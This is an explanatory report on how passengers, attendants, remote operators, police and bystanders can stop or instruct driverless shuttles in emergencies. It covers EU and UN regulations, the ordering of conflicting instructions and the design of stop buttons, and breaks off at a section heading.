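# Passenger Override and Emergency Control in Driverless Shuttles

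## What a driver does in an emergency and who is left without one

A driverless shuttle is a small bus, usually electric, that carries passengers over short distances and has no steering wheel, pedals or driver's seat. An automated driving system (ADS), made up of hardware and software, steers and brakes the shuttle without a human driver. Operators run these shuttles on campuses, in resorts and business parks and on some city streets, often to link a station or car park with places a little too far to walk. On a conventional bus, the driver is also responsible for pulling over, opening the doors and calling an ambulance when something goes wrong. Passenger override and emergency control are the arrangements that let other people do these things, for instance through a stop button, a voice line to a control centre or a procedure for fire crews.

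### The vehicle and its passengers

Strauß, Pinke and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic Approach to Safe Operation for Driverless Shuttles During Development*, drew on the experience of the car-parts maker Continental, which has run driverless shuttles in Germany, the United States, China and Japan. The typical shuttle they describe has the capacity of a small bus, a top speed of about 20 km/h, and a route on private or suburban roads. It is most useful when people can summon it. They built their prototype from an EasyMile EZ10, a minibus that holds ten people. Some newer vehicles are faster. The Robobus, made by the Chinese company WeRide, is six metres long, carries eight passengers and can reach 40 km/h on its route near Valence in France, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International.

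Other shuttles keep to a fixed route. Seoul's Cheonggye A01 makes a 4.8-kilometre loop with 11 marked stops, and passengers board by tapping an ordinary transit card (Lee, 2026, *Seoul launches driverless night bus along Cheonggye Stream*).

Some designs also have room for standing passengers, who may be hurt if the shuttle brakes hard. Seidl, Edwards and colleagues, in *Adapting Approval Regulations to Accommodate Automated Vehicles*, proposed a new British class for driverless vehicles with a top speed between 10 and 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h). One design they had in mind was a six-seat shuttle with standing room. It fits no existing British category, because a vehicle must have at least ten seats to carry standing passengers. They also found that standing in such a light vehicle could expose people to unreasonable risk in hard braking or a collision. They therefore proposed offering manufacturers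 two crash standards, the easier of which allows standing passengers but restricts where the vehicle may run. They had no collision data, because low-speed vehicles of this kind were not in widespread use, and relied partly on expert judgement.

Robotaxis and shuttles differ more in their passengers than in their technology. *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless* (Dnistran) describes a service in Las Vegas whose customers hail a driverless car through the Uber app. The booking gives the company an account to contact, and the people inside usually know one another. Shuttle passengers are mostly strangers. The control centre can learn from a tapped card that someone boarded, but not whether that person can manage a step or whether a child is travelling alone. A passenger who stops a shuttle also stops everyone else on board. Evidence from robotaxis applies to shuttles only when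 these differences are taken into account.

### Services with and without an attendant

Services called driverless often carry a staff member who can intervene, and sometimes that person sits at the steering wheel. Atlanta's ATL Spoke shuttles, which started in June 2026, always carry a trained attendant who can stop or move the vehicle. According to WSB-TV's *New driverless shuttles hitting the Atlanta streets* (2026), the attendants are in constant touch with a command centre. Seoul's autonomous night taxis and early-morning buses still had a backup driver behind the wheel in mid-November 2026, according to CNN Indonesia's *19 Taksi Tanpa Sopir Beroperasi di Seoul, Dipesan Lewat Aplikasi* (2026), although its headline calls the taxis driverless. In Cambridge, England, a person sits in the driving seat of the trial buses to react to an emergency. Wolmar (2026), in *The useless bus*, attributes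 this to the lack of British legislation allowing genuinely driverless vehicles on the road.

When the Cheonggye A01 began running in September 2025, it carried a test operator at all times to deal with emergencies, along with up to eight passengers (Seoul Metropolitan Government, 2025). The operator was not to take part in the driving, according to Lee (2025) in *Seoul to unveil South Korea’s first self-driving shuttle in September*. The shuttle switched to night running on 22 October 2026, and the announcements of the change do not specify whether the operator still rides along, though this seems likely. That same month, a city official told Jung (2026), in *Bus, taxi workers feel vulnerable over self-driving future*, that safety drivers and monitoring staff would remain necessary as the technology develops.

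The clearest case of a shuttle with no staff on board comes from Singapore. On 17 July 2025, WeRide's Robobus received clearance to run at Resorts World Sentosa without a safety officer, according to the Singapore Land Authority's *Geospatial Power! WeRide* (2025). WeRide says in Highways News' *WeRide launches fully autonomous bus operations in Singapore* that it had by then run the service for a year and carried tens of thousands of passengers. WeRide (2025) also announced a "fully driverless" service on open roads near Valence. These 2025 announcements, largely the company's own, do not establish how either service was staffed in December 2026.

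Most experience of emergencies on shuttles comes from vehicles with an attendant, who is not quite equivalent to a driver. Strauß and colleagues point out that a standing safety operator may be unable to reach the emergency button when a fault makes the vehicle brake or swerve violently. They also expect an operator whose shuttle nearly always works well to become somewhat distracted and so react more slowly.

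### The driver's duties

Yoo, an official of a Seoul bus union, told Jung that drivers also answer passengers' questions, prevent injuries at the doors and handle unexpected incidents. He represents workers whose jobs are at stake, but transport agencies and researchers give their shuttle attendants similar duties. According to NCDOT's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023), the attendant on North Carolina's CASSI shuttle can take manual control, assist passengers who use wheelchairs and answer questions. Mcity, a research partnership at the University of Michigan, launched two shuttles with "safety conductors" in 2018. The conductors checked that riders were seated and belted, and they knew how to disconnect the batteries after a crash.

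A driver's job in an emergency can be divided into nine duties. On a shuttle without a driver or attendant, each duty has to pass to the vehicle, a passenger, the control centre or someone outside.

| The driver's duty | What it involves | Who or what can take it over |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | See, hear or smell that something is wrong | Sensors, passengers, control-centre staff watching the cameras, passers-by |
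| Judge | Work out how serious it is and what can wait | Control-centre staff; passengers, if nobody answers them; the ADS, for faults it can detect |
| Stop | Bring the bus to a standstill in a tolerable place | The ADS, by itself or after a passenger or the control centre asks for it |
| Inform | Tell passengers what is happening and what to do | Recorded announcements, screens, control-centre staff by voice |
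| Call for help | Reach the ambulance, fire service or police and give the location | Control-centre staff, any passenger with a phone |
| Open the doors | Release them when people can step out safely | The vehicle, the control centre, a passenger, a rescue crew |
| Help people out | Lower the ramp, lift, guide, carry | Other passengers, passers-by, rescue crews |
| Obey the police | Follow the directions of a road safety agent, meaning a police officer, firefighter, traffic warden or other official whom road users must obey | The ADS, if it can recognise the directions; otherwise the control centre |
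| Restore order | Calm a quarrel, account for everybody, decide whether to go on | Control-centre staff by voice, police, staff sent by the transport operator (the company or authority that runs the service) |

Some of these transfers only require sending a signal somewhere else. Current vehicle rules assume that a brake fault lights a red lamp in front of a driver. Seidl and colleagues propose that the fault send an electronic signal to the ADS instead, and that warnings in general lead either to a suitable reaction by the vehicle or to a message to a remote control centre. The task of noticing emergencies is harder to transfer. Strauß and colleagues explain that the emergency buttons inside a shuttle let passengers react to an emergency the vehicle did not recognise, so the design already relies on passengers to notice some emergencies. Ramps and lifts are the only technical substitutes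 for a driver who helps people out.

Even the seemingly simple task of informing passengers can fail. In *핸들은 스스로 돌렸지만…'달릴고양'엔 사람 손이 필요했다*, reporters 송 and 김 (2026) found that the passenger screen had frozen and there were no voice announcements on an autonomous bus in Goyang, South Korea, on its second day of regular service. Riders had to compare a route map stuck to the window with the names on the stops outside. They could ask the safety driver, and nothing else was wrong.

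Splitting a driver's emergency duties among different people and machines is a difficulty in itself, because every step then depends on a message getting through. A driver who smells burning can judge the danger, brake and shout a warning within a few seconds, without consulting anybody.

### Terms for what the vehicle does

The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the ADS is designed to work. A system that handles all the driving within those limits, without human intervention, is "Level 4" on the industry's usual scale. In practice, the domain describes conditions outside the vehicle. The scheme that Strauß and colleagues used to analyse a route has six layers, none of which covers the passenger cabin: the street, traffic infrastructure, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, the environment, and data links. A shuttle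 on a dry, familiar road can therefore be well within its operational design domain while a passenger is having a seizure.

When the ADS can't or shouldn't continue the trip, it carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, bringing the vehicle to a stop in the safest place it can reach. If no safer place is immediately available, it makes a stop in path, a controlled stop in the current lane. The resulting stable, stopped state is called the minimal risk condition. Legislators have used the idea as a substitute for a human. Michigan's 2016 law, as Mcity summarises it, requires either that the person operating an automated vehicle be able to take control in an emergency or that the vehicle be capable of reaching a minimal risk condition. Stopping removes most of the danger that comes from driving, but it doesn't protect passengers from other dangers, such as a fire under the seats.

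### Questions, instructions and their order

People on board or outside the vehicle can make information requests or give control instructions. An information request is a question to the vehicle or its control centre, such as "Which stop is next?", and does not change how the vehicle moves. A control instruction is any input meant to change what the vehicle does, even if it is phrased as a question, such as "Can you let me off here?" A control instruction becomes an override if it takes precedence over what the ADS had planned. On the Continental prototype, the on-board safety operator's commands overruled all others, so that it would be clear who was in charge when inputs conflicted.

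The more a control instruction changes, the more the person giving it needs to know. The mildest is the emergency call, a voice, video or text connection that a passenger opens to the control centre. It doesn't change the vehicle's motion, but it can lead to any of the other instructions. The next is the stop request, in which a passenger asks to end the trip at once because of a perceived emergency. It takes little knowledge to make but carries some risk. Standing passengers may fall, and Mcity had the university's bus drivers trained not to follow its shuttles too closely because the shuttles can stop quickly.

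Opening the doors is more serious, because it may let people out into traffic. Rerouting changes where everyone on board ends up. An instruction to move off is more serious still, because it takes the vehicle out of a stable state. Moving off needlessly can drag along someone whose coat is caught in the door, whereas an unnecessary stop usually just causes a delay. Steering is the most serious intervention, since a person replaces the ADS and needs a clear view and a prompt response from the vehicle. Seidl and colleagues found no existing regulation suited to manual operation of such vehicles, even at very low speed, and had to draft one. A remote operator, who can assist or instruct the vehicle from the control centre, has narrower powers than a driver, and these limits matter most for interventions such as steering.

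### Need, danger and emergency

The right instruction depends on the situation. In a case of need, such as feeling unwell or missing a stop, a passenger needs something the planned trip does not provide, and a few minutes' delay does no serious harm. In a case of danger, such as one passenger threatening another or a flooded road ahead, harm has not begun but is likely if the trip continues as planned, and there is usually time for somebody with a better view to judge what to do. In an emergency, such as a fire or a collision, harm has begun or is seconds away, and waiting for a considered judgement may do more harm than acting on a poor one.

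A case can move from one class to another. A passenger who feels faint is a case of need, but if he stops breathing he belongs in a different class. Cases in the same class can also require different instructions. Stopping is clearly right when the road ahead is flooded, but stopping for a threatening passenger may trap the victim with him unless the doors open or help is close.

### Smoke in the cabin

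A shuttle is travelling at 20 km/h with smoke in the cabin and no attendant on board. Its eight passengers include a wheelchair user and a child travelling alone. This situation calls for nearly all of a driver's duties at once.

At that speed the shuttle covers about 55 metres every ten seconds. Nobody on board can be sure whether the smoke is coming from the traction battery, a phone in somebody's bag, or a fire in the street through the ventilation. The passengers do not know one another. The wheelchair user cannot leave without a ramp, a lift or people to carry them. The CASSI rules would have kept the child off the shuttle, because they require an adult with every passenger aged 15 or under, but the Cheonggye A01 opened to anyone with a transit card. The control centre has a camera in the cabin, but a remote operator may not be watching it, and nobody has called the fire service.

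## Who may ask the vehicle for information and who may instruct it

Any of the eight passengers in the smoke-filled shuttle may be the first to act, and the vehicle has almost no information about them. The person reaching for the button could be the child, a commuter frightened by somebody's vape, or an electrician who recognises the smell of burning insulation. Designers therefore have to decide in advance which instructions the shuttle accepts from whom, and when it requires proof of identity. EU law sets fairly detailed rules on this for vehicles of this kind.

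### The European rules

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for type-approval, the official confirmation that a vehicle model meets the rules for sale, of the automated driving system (ADS) in a fully automated vehicle. It covers vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that carry them on a predefined route with fixed end points, and cars that park themselves. A shuttle belongs to one of the first two groups. Member states can still regulate how these vehicles circulate and how safely local transport services run them, so a national authority can add its own rules on, for example, staffing or unaccompanied children.

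Occupants must receive adequate information about safety hazards. They must also be able to request a minimal risk manoeuvre and, in an emergency, to get out once the vehicle has stopped. If the manufacturer's safety concept includes a remote operator, occupants must be able to call that person over an audiovisual link, and the operator must be able to see the cabin and the vehicle's surroundings and open powered doors. These provisions refer to "vehicle occupants" without any condition of age, ticket or identity, so a child travelling alone has the same power to end the trip as an adult.

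Staff have more powers, but none of them amounts to driving. An attendant ("on-board operator" in the regulation) may switch the ADS on or off, start a minimal risk manoeuvre, confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes at a standstill, and change the route or the stops. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the attendant may also ask the ADS to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h. A remote operator may do all this from outside the vehicle, provided it is safe, while the ADS continues to drive. A separate provision lets someone drive the vehicle by hand at up to 6 km/h for maintenance or after a minimal risk manoeuvre. If that person uses a remote control, they must stay within 10 metres of the vehicle and keep it in sight.

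In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules, mainly for cars that park themselves. Until then, manufacturers could sell fully automated vehicles only under a small-series scheme, which caps registrations at 1,500 per vehicle type per year. The amendment starts to lift that cap for self-parking cars. It still applies to shuttles, and the provisions on occupants have not changed.

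The amendment also introduces override tests, again only for self-parking. A tester has to show that a person outside the car can override or deactivate the system, and that a person inside can do so with the car's own controls. After someone inside intervenes, driving continues according to the manufacturer's "declared strategy", so the manufacturer has considerable influence over what the intervention achieves. A shuttle without a steering wheel or pedals would need a different test of passenger override.

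### Roles and powers

The EU rules do not mention some people who may also want to ask a shuttle for information or instruct it, such as a parent at home or a pedestrian who sees flames under the floor. The table sets out a workable division of powers. Its entries for passengers, attendants and remote operators largely follow the EU rules, and the other entries are a proposal based on similar reasoning.

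| Role | What they may ask | What they may order | Means of identification | Ground for the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any passenger | Where the shuttle is, why it has stopped, what happens next | A stop; a way out at a standstill; a call to the control centre | Presence on board | They are exposed to the danger and may notice it first |
| Child or other dependent passenger | The same, with answers they can follow | The same | Presence on board; a booking may show that they need help | The danger is the same, and nobody else may be looking after them |
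| Absent person who booked, or a guardian | Location, arrival time, whether something has gone wrong | Nothing directly; they may ask the control centre for a different stop or a call to the passenger | Account login and a recorded link to the passenger | A contract or parental responsibility |
| Attendant | The vehicle's condition and plans | A stop, a restart, a short crawl, a change of route | Staff card, key or code | Training, and a direct view of the cabin |
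| Remote operator | The same, plus camera images | The same where safe, plus opening the doors | Login at a secured workstation | Training, and delegation by the transport operator |
| Transport operator | Fleet status and records | Routes, timetables and suspension of the service; individual vehicles only through a remote operator | Named staff accounts | It answers for the service |
| Road safety agent | How many people are on board, whether the shuttle can move, how to reach the control centre | Stop, pull over, give way, move away, avoid a road | Uniform, signals, or a check by the control centre | Traffic law |
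| Bystander | How to reach the control centre, whether the shuttle is about to move | Nothing by right; they may report a danger | None | A warning can be correct whoever gives it |

Even answering a request for information can do harm. Someone who booked a ride for a former partner could use the app to find out where that person gets off. An adult passenger should therefore be able to see who is following the trip and stop them from following it, whereas the parent of a young child has good reason to keep following. Fire crews, unlike bystanders, need to know how many people are inside.

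Control centre staff who can watch a shuttle need not be able to instruct it. DGITM's *Remote intervention* (2024), a document from the French transport administration, distinguishes the operator, who carries out interventions, from the supervisor, who checks that staff follow the procedures. A supervisor needs to see the records and live video but does not need a control that moves the shuttle. The same applies to a manager who wants a late vehicle to make up time.

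A bystander has no recognised power over the shuttle but can stop it by stepping in front of it, because the ADS has to respond to pedestrians. This is useful when the bystander has seen a fire, but it also makes the shuttle vulnerable to anyone who means harm. Manufacturers seeking EU approval must explain how their design protects against simple unauthorised intervention, but requiring a login cannot prevent someone from stopping the shuttle by standing in the road.

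### Why anyone may stop and few may set off

Most designs share a simple principle. Anyone on board may ask the vehicle to stop, without identification, while only identified and trained people may set it moving or change its path. The case for this rests on the cost of mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a stop request reflects a real emergency, *L* the harm from ignoring a real one, and *D* the harm from stopping needlessly. Obeying is the better choice when

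*pL* > (1 − *p*)*D*, which is the same as *p* > *D*/(*D* + *L*).

If ignoring a real emergency is a hundred times as bad as a needless stop, the shuttle should obey a passenger's request to stop whenever the chance of a real emergency is more than about 1%. Knowing who the passenger is barely changes that estimate. Someone without a ticket can smell smoke as well as a registered customer can, and checking who they are delays the stop.

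With an instruction to move off, by contrast, obeying wrongly does more harm than refusing wrongly. Let *q* be the probability that moving is safe, *H* the harm from moving when it isn't, and *W* the harm from waiting when moving would have been safe. The instruction is worth obeying only if *q* > *H*/(*H* + *W*). If *H* is a hundred times *W*, because somebody's coat may be caught in the door, the person giving the instruction has to be about 99% sure. A seated passenger who cannot see the door or the road behind has no basis for being that sure. The ratios are invented, and the argument fails wherever stopping is as dangerous as going on.

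Philosophers have reached a similar division by different reasoning. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions for human control of a machine. "Tracking" requires the machine's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of the situation. "Tracing" requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand what it can do and their own responsibility for it. A stop button helps with tracking because a passenger may have a good reason to end the trip, such as chest pain, that road sensors can't detect. Letting passengers order the shuttle to move is harder to reconcile with tracing, because someone who boarded two minutes ago can hardly answer for the manoeuvre that follows. The two conditions don't specify how quickly the shuttle must respond, and a button that passengers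 don't understand would satisfy neither very well.

Industry advice gives passengers less control than EU law does. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for Passenger-Initiated Emergency Trip Interruption* recommends that every driverless vehicle in a managed fleet have an emergency stop, an emergency call or both. A vehicle with only a call button would meet this recommendation, but its passengers would have to persuade a remote operator to act. Under the EU rules, every approved vehicle must let passengers request a stop, but it must have a call function only if its safety concept includes a remote operator. The consortium's own reasoning supports the EU's choice. It explained in WardsAuto's *Paving the Way for Passenger Options in Autonomous Vehicles* that the vehicles will handle driving problems themselves, but passengers may need to interrupt a trip for reasons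 unrelated to driving. In such cases, the passenger may know something that neither the ADS nor the control centre does.

Under the European Commission's regulation, a vehicle may leave the minimal risk condition once the self-checks of the ADS, an operator, or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop has gone. A self-check can confirm that a sensor is working again, but not that a passenger has stopped choking or that a smoking phone has been removed from the cabin. If self-checks alone were enough, a shuttle that stopped at a passenger's request could detect no fault and drive on with the emergency unresolved. The transport operator can prevent this by requiring a remote operator to look into the cabin and speak to the passengers before any such restart.

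### Where stopping makes things worse

*Passenger initiated Emergency Stop* (2019), an industry paper on driverless ride-hailing, is mainly concerned that a quick stop can create new risks, for example if the vehicle halts needlessly in the middle of fast traffic. The EU rules reduce this danger by letting the passenger decide to end the trip while the ADS looks for the safest possible place to stop, given the traffic and the road. Any passenger can therefore request a stop but cannot choose the exact spot, which works well for some hazards and badly for others.

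A level crossing is the easiest case if the shuttle is still moving. A six-metre vehicle travelling at 20 km/h takes about three seconds to clear a ten-metre-wide crossing. The ADS can accept the stop request, announce that it is about to stop, and stop once the shuttle is off the crossing. Hardly any emergency in the cabin gets much worse in three seconds, whereas a train could kill everyone on board.

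If the shuttle has already stopped on the rails, the principle leads to the wrong result, because moving is now the safe course and the passengers have no power to order it. An operator could ask the ADS to creep forward at 6 km/h, which would clear the same crossing in about ten seconds, but only after noticing the problem or answering a call, and only if the vehicle can still move. A "clear the crossing" button could let any passenger order the move. Passengers would need very little knowledge to use it, since the ADS would still check the road ahead, but someone might press it while others were climbing out. It would be better for the ADS to move off the crossing by itself whenever it can, provided that the doors are shut and nobody is in the way. If it can't, the passengers need to get out without waiting for permission.

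Whether a shuttle should stop in a tunnel depends on the distances to the exits and the kind of emergency. At 20 km/h, a shuttle takes 54 seconds to cover 300 metres. If a passenger has chest pain, it should probably drive on, because an ambulance can reach the tunnel mouth more easily. If passengers are breathing thick smoke, 54 seconds may be far too long, although stopping would leave them in an enclosed space filling with the same smoke. A blanket rule against stopping in tunnels would keep people inside a burning vehicle. A more defensible rule is to drive on if the shuttle can get out within a short fixed time and otherwise to stop near an exit. Road authorities would have to supply the exit locations, since a passenger may not know them and the ADS can't smell smoke.

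Stopping the shuttle can help an attacker. A group that surrounds the shuttle wants it to stand still, and an attacker inside can press the same button as the victim. Passengers in a surrounded shuttle might well prefer to drive on, but the ADS may not push through the crowd, because the EU rules forbid ranking the protection of people outside the vehicle below that of the people inside. If an attacker on board presses the button on an empty road, the stop will isolate his victim there. The emergency call is better in this case, since a remote operator can listen, alert the police and pick a busy, well-lit stopping place. Even so, a victim who wants to get out at once should be able to stop the vehicle without explaining why, because explaining may be dangerous.

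### The United Nations rules

*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, approved the first global rules for automated driving in June 2026. The rules are set out in two texts, one for each of two treaties. UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals, and Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States.

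After the vote, the United Nations (2026) sent Regulation 185 to governments as a draft on 30 July 2026. The regulation will count as adopted and take effect six months later, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. That would be about 30 January 2027, some seven months after the vote. The global technical regulation has no common date for taking effect in national law. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, each member begins its own process for adopting all or part of the text once the forum has voted, and must explain in writing if it decides that it can't.

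Regulation 185 covers minibuses and buses as well as cars, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page from a service that tracks vehicle rules. Japan's representative told the forum in March that both drafts relied less on strict tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, a documented case that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring after launch. This approach lets manufacturers design emergency controls for an unusual vehicle, but it also makes it harder for passengers to predict what a control will do from one shuttle to the next.

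A fallback user is a person who must be ready to take over the driving when the ADS issues a request. In the UN texts, ADSF-2 refers to automated driving features that do not rely on such a person, as on a shuttle without a driver's seat. In April 2026 SAE, an engineering standards body, proposed guidance to clarify that these features must meet no lower standard when the vehicle leaves its operational design domain. Under the proposal, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), these features too must aim to stop in a safe location and comply with traffic rules. The stop must therefore never depend on a passenger who can drive. Other differences between vehicles with and without a fallback user were still unsettled. The experts recommended leaving out an explanation of how each would come to a safe halt because they had not fully explored the matter (GlobalAutoRegs,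 2026).

Much of the later discussion of users is about people who can take the wheel. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed clarifying that the ADS must respond when a user asks to deactivate it, with safeguards in case the user then drives badly (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). For a shuttle passenger, deactivation without a controlled stop would be useless or dangerous. The GlobalAutoRegs summaries mention no equivalent of the EU passenger's stop request, but they are short and may omit one. For now, the EU regulation is the clearer guide to what passengers can demand.

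The UN drafts were also vague about the control centre. The draft of Regulation 185 referred to remote functions 19 times but defined only remote termination, according to another GlobalAutoRegs summary. Remote termination disables the automated driving features until somebody lifts the order. In October Britain proposed distinguishing it from remote fleet management, which involves only observation; remote assistance, in which staff supply information while the ADS drives; and remote driving. These distinctions affect who takes precedence, because a remote operator who can only offer information cannot overrule anyone. Governments may adopt a guidance document on both texts in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

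### When instructions conflict

Two passengers may disagree about the smoke. One presses the stop button, and another shouts that the station is only 200 metres ahead, with staff and a level platform. At 20 km/h, the shuttle would get there in 36 seconds. Passengers cannot instruct it to carry on, so under the principle described above it stops. A vote would be a poor alternative, since the seven people who feel well cannot know how the eighth feels. But the second passenger may be right, because the wheelchair user could leave far more easily at the station. That information should go to the remote operator, who can compare it with the camera picture and move the stopping place if there is time.

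A conflict with the police is harder because both sides may have good reasons. For example, officers clearing a street because of a gas leak may wave the shuttle on while a passenger presses the stop button because the person beside them is having a seizure, and neither knows about the other's emergency. The shuttle should follow the police direction to leave, and the stop request should stay active until it has left the danger area. Meanwhile, the remote operator tells the police that the sick passenger needs an ambulance at the new stopping place. If the emergency is a fire on board, the passengers should get out before anyone moves the vehicle, and the remote operator has to tell the officers this.

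The draft global regulation also lets the police end a standstill. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers and suppliers in the United States, quoted a requirement that a vehicle remain stationary after a collision "unless directed by a road safety agent". It objected that this seemed to assume an agent would be nearby immediately, although response times vary widely. The objection is fair for a shuttle stopped on a railway line. The EU rule instead lets a vehicle resume once self-checks or an operator confirm that it is safe to operate, which avoids the wait but leaves more to the company's judgement.

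A parent using a guardian's app may give instructions that conflict with the child's. Suppose there is smoke in the shuttle and the child presses the stop button, while a parent who sees only a dot on a map taps "continue to school". The child's request should win because only the child is in the smoke. The parent may then tell the control centre who will collect the child, or that the child has asthma. If instead the parent wants to stop the shuttle and the child wants to stay on, the app should open an urgent call to the control centre. On a shared shuttle, the parent has authority over the child but not over the seven other passengers, whose trip would also end. The case would be different in a robotaxi carrying the child alone, because a remote stop by the parent would affect no other passengers.

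These cases suggest the following order, from the highest priority to the lowest:

1. Avoiding a collision, which the ADS does whatever anybody has ordered.
2. A direction from a road safety agent, once the vehicle or the control centre has recognised it.
3. A stop request from anyone on board, or a stop that an attendant or remote operator orders.
4. An instruction from an attendant or remote operator to move off or change the route.
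5. The transport operator's routes and timetable.
6. A request from the absent person who booked the trip, or from a guardian.

The Continental prototype uses a simpler order of authority, in which the onboard safety operator outranks everyone else. This suits a trial in which a trained person can see both the cabin and the road. On a shuttle without an attendant, nobody has that view. If a remote operator ranked highest, they could cancel a passenger's request after only glancing at a dark or smoky camera image.

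Still, there is a reasonable case for letting the remote operator cancel a stop. Operators will know about the tunnel ahead, and they may recognise a prank. But if they can cancel a stop, the passenger can only request one, and the person who decides has an employer that wants the service to keep moving. A compromise would let the operator postpone the stop for a limited time but never cancel it. With a 20-second limit, the shuttle in the smoke case could not reach the station before stopping. That is probably the right result if the smoke is thick, but if there is only a faint smell, it deprives the wheelchair user of an easy exit. Any fixed limit will be wrong in some cases, though passengers can at least know what it is.

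Another objection to putting the ADS first is that the ADS itself may have failed. A passenger who presses the button because the shuttle is heading for a canal needs a stop that does not rely on the faulty software, yet under the EU rule the request goes to the ADS. The second place on the list is also open to abuse, because an impostor in a convincing uniform could use it to move the shuttle. An order to stop should therefore need less proof than an order to follow an officer down a side street.

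A fixed order of priority among people is needed when nobody can judge the danger correctly within seconds. Some objectors would rank the dangers instead of the people, with a fire above a missed connection whoever reports it. This is closer to how a driver thinks, but it requires somebody to make that judgement in time. A fixed order also gives investigators something to check afterwards. The EU rules require vehicles to record the remote operator's inputs and every minimal risk manoeuvre, but they provide no separate entry for a passenger's request. Unless the manufacturer adds one, the data may show that a remote operator sent the shuttle on without showing that a passenger had asked it to stop.

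### A public right to override

Bystanders have no place in this order, although a driverless shuttle can block their street or stop across their doorway. A general public right to override automated city systems would give them one. It would cover shuttles, traffic lights and access gates alike, on the grounds that people should be able to countermand machines that make decisions in public space. The best argument for such a right is that residents live with the results without having agreed to them. A passenger can refuse to board, but someone whose ambulance is stuck behind a stationary shuttle has no such choice and can't ask a driver to pull forward.

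The right would be dangerous if taken literally. A resident who overrides a traffic light affects everyone at the junction, and a passer-by who could send a shuttle away might do so while a passenger was still on the ramp. Residents would also disagree with one another, and there is no obvious way to decide between them. A narrower right fits the division between stopping and moving much better. Any member of the public could report a danger, reach a person with authority over the vehicle, and receive an answer within a set time. They could also ask for a shuttle to move away, but a trained operator would decide whether and how to move it. Even this might be too slow for the blocked ambulance, and its crew would need a direct line to the control centre or some way of moving the shuttle themselves.

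## The passenger's stop request, from button to standstill

When a passenger in the smoke-filled shuttle presses the stop button, the vehicle has seconds to confirm the request, find somewhere to stop, warn the traffic behind and brake without throwing anyone to the floor. It must then alert the control centre and stay where it is until an authorised person releases it.

### What passengers can count on

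Whether a shuttle has a stop button depends partly on whose rules its manufacturer follows. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019) recommends a stop feature for every driverless vehicle in commercial ride-hailing, always available and within passengers' reasonable reach. The consortium had in mind a fire in the cabin, violence between passengers, or an outside event such as an earthquake. The same industry paper warns against needless stops in fast traffic.

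A year later, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium acknowledged that the industry had not agreed on how much control passengers should have, given that interrupting a trip can have unexpected effects in traffic. The consortium's advice allows a call button instead of a stop control, but relying on a call delays the stop. If a remote operator takes 15 seconds to answer and another 10 to understand the problem, a shuttle at 20 km/h travels almost 140 metres before anyone orders it to stop.

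Both industry documents are voluntary, but the passenger's stop request is binding in EU law. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Regulation* (2021) is an earlier working draft of that law with margin comments, mostly from manufacturers and industry associations and a few from Germany and the Netherlands. It let occupants request the manoeuvre "in case of emergency". In the adopted text, those words apply to the doors and exits instead, and the request has no condition. On a plain reading, a passenger who feels sick and wants to get off may also use it, but the 2019 industry paper treats any use outside an emergency as misuse.

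The European Commission's March 2026 amendment also left the rules on braking and release unchanged, so the current consolidated version, dated 24 March 2026, keeps the 2022 wording.

### The button

EU law leaves the form of the stop control to the manufacturer. It requires unambiguous signs for the audiovisual link to the control centre, such as the standard emergency-telephone symbol, but does not require them for the stop control.

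A red stop button could confuse shuttle passengers because red is used for two kinds of stop. On factory machines, an emergency stop is usually a red, mushroom-shaped button on a yellow background. On many ordinary buses, a red button marked "stop" asks the driver to pull in at the next stop. A passenger who confuses the two could halt the shuttle in the road when they only wanted to get off at the next stop, or could press the next-stop button in a fire and leave the shuttle moving. Giving the buttons different shapes and positions helps, as does labelling them clearly, for example "next stop" and "emergency stop".

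To discourage misuse, the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium suggests warning labels, careful placement or a control that takes two movements, such as lifting a cover and then pressing. It also asks developers to consider passengers who may be unable to work the control, and the two aims conflict. If a cover takes one second to lift, a shuttle moving at 20 km/h travels another 5.6 metres. That delay is acceptable, but someone with weak hands may never get the cover open. If the button must be held for three seconds, the shuttle travels almost 17 metres before the button responds, and a frightened passenger may let go too soon. A raised collar around the button keeps off elbows and bags without requiring a second movement.

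Strauß and colleagues describe a Continental prototype with two emergency buttons. Passengers may find such buttons even harder to reach than a standing safety operator does, because a wheelchair user can't cross a crowded cabin and a child can't reach a panel near the ceiling. At least one button should be beside the wheelchair space and low enough for a child. A low position also helps in a fire, because smoke gathers under the roof first.

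Some buttons have two functions. The prototype uses a bus door system that stays closed when it fails. Because the shuttle lacks a bus's second door, the engineers added an emergency button that disables the door system. Pressing it while the shuttle is moving also triggers a soft stop, which is sensible because anyone trying to leave a moving vehicle needs it to stop first. A combined stop and call button is also useful, provided that one press does both. If a short press calls the control centre and a long one stops the shuttle, passengers have to remember which is which in an emergency, when they are least able to.

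### Confirmation and the search for a place

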